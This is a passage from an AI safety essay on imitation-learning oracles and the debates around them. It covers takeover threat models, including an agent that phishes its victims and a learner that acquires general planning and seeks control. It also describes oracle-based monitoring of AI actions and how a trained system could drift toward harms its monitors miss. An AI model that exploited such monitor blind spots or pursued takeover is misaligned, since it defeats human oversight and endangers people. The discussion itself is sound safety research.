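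The strength of Dai's objection depends on the form of the answers. If the label is a number and the loss is squared error, the oracle only needs to predict the mean answer and can ignore the quirks that make individuals differ from it. But if an engineer writes a 500-word answer, and even a good model has an average log loss of 2 per word, the total loss is 1,000. Knowing which of two equally likely conclusions she reached would reduce that total by only ln 2, or about 0.7, so training would reward the oracle almost entirely for predicting her choice of words. Operators could reduce this waste by asking for numbers or multiple-choice answers, but they would lose the explanations.

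Cohen conceded part of the case. Learning chess is far easier than learning to imitate a person, and he agreed that an ideal agent would outperform an ideal imitation at most tasks. Dai gave the example of phishing, which means tricking people into giving away access to their computers. The agent can model its victim directly, whereas the imitation has to predict how its human trainer would picture the victim.

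Cohen cared about which system would arrive first. Let h be the number of training steps a system needs to predict people well, and h + d the number an agent needs to take over the world. Cohen thought a takeover would require a good model of how people reason strategically, so useful imitations would come first, at about h steps. But he guessed that d is much smaller than h. If h were a million and d were 50,000, the imitations would arrive only about 5% sooner. Dai doubted this order, because a system might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people very well. He also asked how many imitations would be needed to overcome other people's defences with merely human skills.

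Cohen's design could make an oracle cheaper by directing human labour to where it teaches the learner most. The learner consults people whenever it expects their next action to teach it more than a set amount, ε, rather than at random. Below that threshold, the gap between its predictions and the household's real behaviour, measured by KL divergence, is less than ε/w, where w is the probability the learner gives to the correct description of the household. With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the gap is below 0.01. But the oracle's own uncertainty would decide which questions get labels, so its operators would lose the protection of a random draw that the oracle cannot foresee. Dai was unsure which method was better overall.

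Cohen withdrew one task, learning new skills from a textbook, from his list. Imitations would work much faster than the people they copy, so a person called in to supply the next action could review perhaps the last hundred exchanges, but not everything the imitations had read. Dai pointed out that the imitations would, in effect, periodically lose their long-term memory.

### Can a machine imitate months of learning?

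Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth, debated the same difficulty in 2025. Byrnes held that imitation can capture how people think over seconds but not how they learn over weeks and months. A language model trained by imitation is strong in fields people already understand, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same when it works out something new. Byrnes concluded that replacing people with such imitations would lose most of their ability to develop new ideas. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too.

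Byrnes answered with an analogy to AlphaZero, a successor to the self-taught Go program that also learned chess by playing itself. Suppose developers stop training AlphaZero at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and show an ordinary neural network the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500. Then they freeze the network's weights and have it continue improving from there. Could it reach 3500? By the standard rating formula, a player rated 2500 would score about three points in a thousand games against one rated 3500.

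Both men agreed that a network can easily copy AlphaZero as it plays at a given moment. Copying how it improves is much harder. AlphaZero plays games, searches ahead from each position and adjusts its weights to fit what it finds, millions of times over. A network with frozen weights would have to reproduce all of this in its temporary calculations.

Wyeth at first called the claim about reaching 3500 certainly false. Byrnes asked why a future imitator should then be able to continue human scientific progress, which also comes from a long process of learning. Wyeth replied that he hadn't understood the claim to cover future methods. He thought a future imitator could both reach 3500 and continue scientific progress if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

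The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that a language model could do this by writing out a Go position and its estimates for all 361 points as text, considering 14 moves and 14 replies to each, and improving its original estimates. Roughly 200 such positions would fit into the text that a large model could process at once in 2025. But the model would then update its weights to match the improved estimates, and Byrnes replied that he had only been arguing that something must update the weights.

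Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. A computer with unlimited power could search through every possible program and find the one that learns the way a person does. Real training only adjusts the weights of one network to match the person as closely as it can, and the weights then stay fixed. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because many people have written at both levels of knowledge. He doubts that they can imitate Joe's learning well enough to follow him through years of building a new field.

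Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text from which developers have removed all linear algebra. They then give it a linear algebra textbook to read, without changing its weights. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that go beyond the book. Each concept depends on earlier ones, and the model has only a fixed number of processing layers in which to make sense of them all before it writes the next word.

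Some readers thought that a model could get around the limit by writing itself notes, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write good ones. Byrnes answered that the model would still have to interpret the notes with the same unchanged weights. Another reader attributed the limit to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, rather than to imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D successive steps of learning in one pass, regardless of how it was trained. A third reader cited research in which networks trained on other systems' learning histories seemed to keep learning. When Byrnes pressed them, this reader conceded that a key graph did not show the network surpassing the system it had copied.

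Wyeth agreed that text in the model's context is probably not enough, but saw no reason in principle why imitation couldn't include changes to the weights. Developers could build a system that keeps learning, and use imitation to choose a learning rule that makes it develop as a person does. Byrnes asked why they shouldn't then run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for a thousand years, since nobody has lived that long. He thought shorter runs on many problems at once would be powerful, but probably still much less capable than AI built in easier ways.

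An oracle trained on unaided human answers keeps learning, because every training episode adjusts its weights. If engineers adopt a better method, their answers change, and the oracle learns the method from those answers. It therefore lags behind them, which matters little for established subjects but a great deal for new ones.

The dispute also matters for the suggestion that operators could ask the oracle what a team would report after a year's work. If hundreds of similar teams have already reported, the oracle may be able to predict the next report without reproducing the year of learning behind it. For the first team in a new field, the oracle would have no similar reports to draw on. Byrnes's argument implies that it would do badly there, while Wyeth's hope depends on a learning method that he described in 2025 as an open technical problem.

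Rivals would also benefit from a method for continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. A rival that learned from the results of its own work would not have to wait for people to make a discovery, whereas an oracle with the same method would only keep up more closely with what people think.

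### How large the gap is

In forecasting, an oracle that perfectly predicted the Metaculus professionals' combined answers would have been well ahead of the team of AI systems in spring 2025, but about level with it by summer 2026. The AI systems had improved by then, while the oracle would still have been limited to the professionals' level.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI systems were already more persuasive than the elite debaters. An oracle trained on the debaters' unaided answers should be only about as persuasive as they are. The scheme's designers welcome this shortfall, but it could drive customers away, since a user choosing between two advisers might well prefer the more convincing one.

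Neither result shows how much the rivals gained from training on something other than human answers. Commercial language models learn from human writing and human ratings as well as from tasks that a program can score, and nobody in these studies trained the same model both ways. The advantage is clearest in mathematics, where correct answers can replace human labels, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. Software can also check whole proofs, as in a system Byrnes mentions that used the program Lean to verify a language model's attempts. Such checks can reward a rival for a proof that no mathematician has found, whereas an oracle's training would penalize it for the same proof until mathematicians started to give that answer.

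People still lead in some areas, such as conditional forecasts. Byrnes also argued in March that language models fail more often in unusual private software projects, whose complications appear nowhere on the internet. If people's advantage in these projects comes from months of working on them, an oracle could share it only if those same people wrote enough of the labels.

The future gap between such an oracle and unrestricted AI matters more than the present one. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth proposes building AI by imitating an individual person. He accepts that this would almost certainly scale worse than training a huge language model and then applying reinforcement learning, and he guesses that the disadvantage is more than a constant factor. If imitation always cost ten times as much for the same work, a careful buyer might still pay for it. But if the rival's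 output per dollar also doubled every year relative to the imitation's, imitation would cost 320 times as much after five years.

A reader's comment, *A world of competing human emulations*, describes two hypothetical organizations, one that restricts itself to copies of human minds and one that designs minds from scratch. The designed minds have a working memory of a million items instead of about seven, and they can split into several thinkers and merge again. An oracle could run on the same hardware as these minds, but training would still reward it for answers typical of people who can keep about seven things in mind.

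### Work for which human judgment is enough

Large numbers of human-level answers can be valuable when the alternative is no human judgment at all. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its operators have enough staff to inspect 100 of them. Staff recognize 80% of the harmful actions they inspect. If they choose actions at random, they will catch one harmful action every 1,250 days on average. An oracle that judged as well as the staff could inspect every action and catch eight harmful ones a day.

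The oracle would also raise false alarms. If people wrongly object to 1% of harmless actions, an oracle that samples their verdicts will object to about 10,000 harmless actions a day. But an oracle trained with log loss estimates what share of people would object to each action, so the staff could review the 100 actions with the highest shares. They could also judge a small random sample without seeing the oracle's verdicts, and these judgments would supply the oracle's training labels.

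This works as long as people can recognize the harm. If some kind of harmful action looks harmless to every inspector, the oracle will approve it every time, and a system trained to avoid the oracle's objections will drift toward such actions. A very capable system might also find them by itself. Christiano proposed a similar plan to replace a human supervisor with a prediction of one. Cohen called it a good way to speed up supervision if a person would recognize an attempt to take over the world, but he didn't expect developers to be in that situation.

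Some users want a machine to apply their own judgment rather than the best available judgment. Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes personal language models that try to emulate their user's values and preferences, to make the user more productive and to protect against increasingly powerful AI systems. Someone who wants a machine to sort her messages as she would gains nothing from a system with superhuman taste. Her own unaided answers are the right target for that job, so the capability ceiling is not a disadvantage.

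### Is the safety worth the price?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a safety reason to accept weaker AI. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A machine that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain in detail how this training would fail.

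Cohen and Hutter reply to six such explanations. In one, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a good predictor must decide what to think about. The part that decides has the goal of predicting accurately, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer, so the simplest account of their effects covers only that calculation. A more complicated account, in which the choices also affect the outside world, would explain nothing more about the past. The part would therefore have no reason to adopt that account or to attempt a takeover.

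The most serious objection to their argument is about how a real network would come to resemble people. Training can check the resemblance only on the cases that come up. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, David Krueger argued that a learner might discover planning in general before it discovered the limited, lazy way people plan, because the general idea is simpler. Cohen replied that a learner weighing possible explanations of human behaviour would quickly discard "this person plans brilliantly toward some goal", since people who did so would act very differently. Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but he pictured a neural network learning through sudden insights that it refines later, and he saw a dangerous period between learning to plan and learning to plan like a human.

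Wyeth favours imitation but doubts that it is safe by default in very large neural networks. He takes seriously another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that predicting a person is harder than being one. A machine can produce a typical answer by simulating a person once, but it may have to simulate that person many times to learn how likely an answer is. If people give a certain answer once in a thousand cases, estimating its probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 simulations. Training may therefore favour shortcuts that need greater-than-human intelligence, and Wyeth accepts that something with aims of its own could arise in the process.

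If so, the oracle would make poor use of its superhuman machinery, giving only human-level answers. Wyeth thinks this could be avoided by making people easier to predict, for example by giving the learner recordings of their brain activity. Simpler answers would also help. If an answerer has only two options, 100 simulations can estimate how often they choose each one to within about five percentage points.

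Cohen and Hutter's argument is most convincing for questions like those in the training data, and drawing training episodes at random from live questions helps keep the two alike. It is less convincing for the vast numbers of fast imitations that made Cohen's original proposal attractive. Cohen hoped that a million tireless people working at 100 times normal speed might be able to police the world, and the fact that no single person has taken over the world is little evidence of what such a group would do. Cohen and Hutter's second point still applies to the group, since most people would not want humanity to die out. An oracle avoids some of this danger because it only answers questions, but that also makes it less useful.

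### What would make developers accept the cost

A developer that adopts the scheme must supply all the human labour and accept a less capable system, while everyone shares the benefit of having one fewer dangerous system. A company that adopts it alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Cohen acknowledged in the original post that even if imitation worked, someone would have to convince every serious AI laboratory that running a superhuman system was too dangerous to attempt.

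Wyeth similarly considers imitation a path forward if developers can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. During a pause, an oracle would only have to be more useful than people, not more useful than unrestricted AI. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, also by Wyeth, adds that a faithful imitation can run faster as computers improve, so it would not fall behind immediately even if its rivals kept advancing. He hopes such imitations would use the time to work on AI safety.

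How much the imitations could achieve depends on whether Byrnes is right about learning. In a two-year pause, one imitation running at 100 times normal speed would do 200 years of work. If it could learn as people do, that would amount to several careers, each building on the last. If it could imitate a person accurately through only a month of learning at a time, it would instead complete 2,400 separate one-month projects, and people would have to absorb the results of one batch before setting the next.

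Without a pause, developers would need customers who value the restriction for its own sake. Wyeth thinks sensible people would trust an imitation of themselves far more than they trust a chatbot, and would give such imitations a larger share of the world's computing power. A hospital or a court might also pay extra for advice from a system that was never rewarded for being convincing, though it would need to verify how the developer had trained the system.

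A developer could also keep its unrestricted system for most work and use an oracle only to judge that system's actions. The developer would pay for the labels and the computing, but would lose the stronger system's ability only on actions that the oracle blocked.
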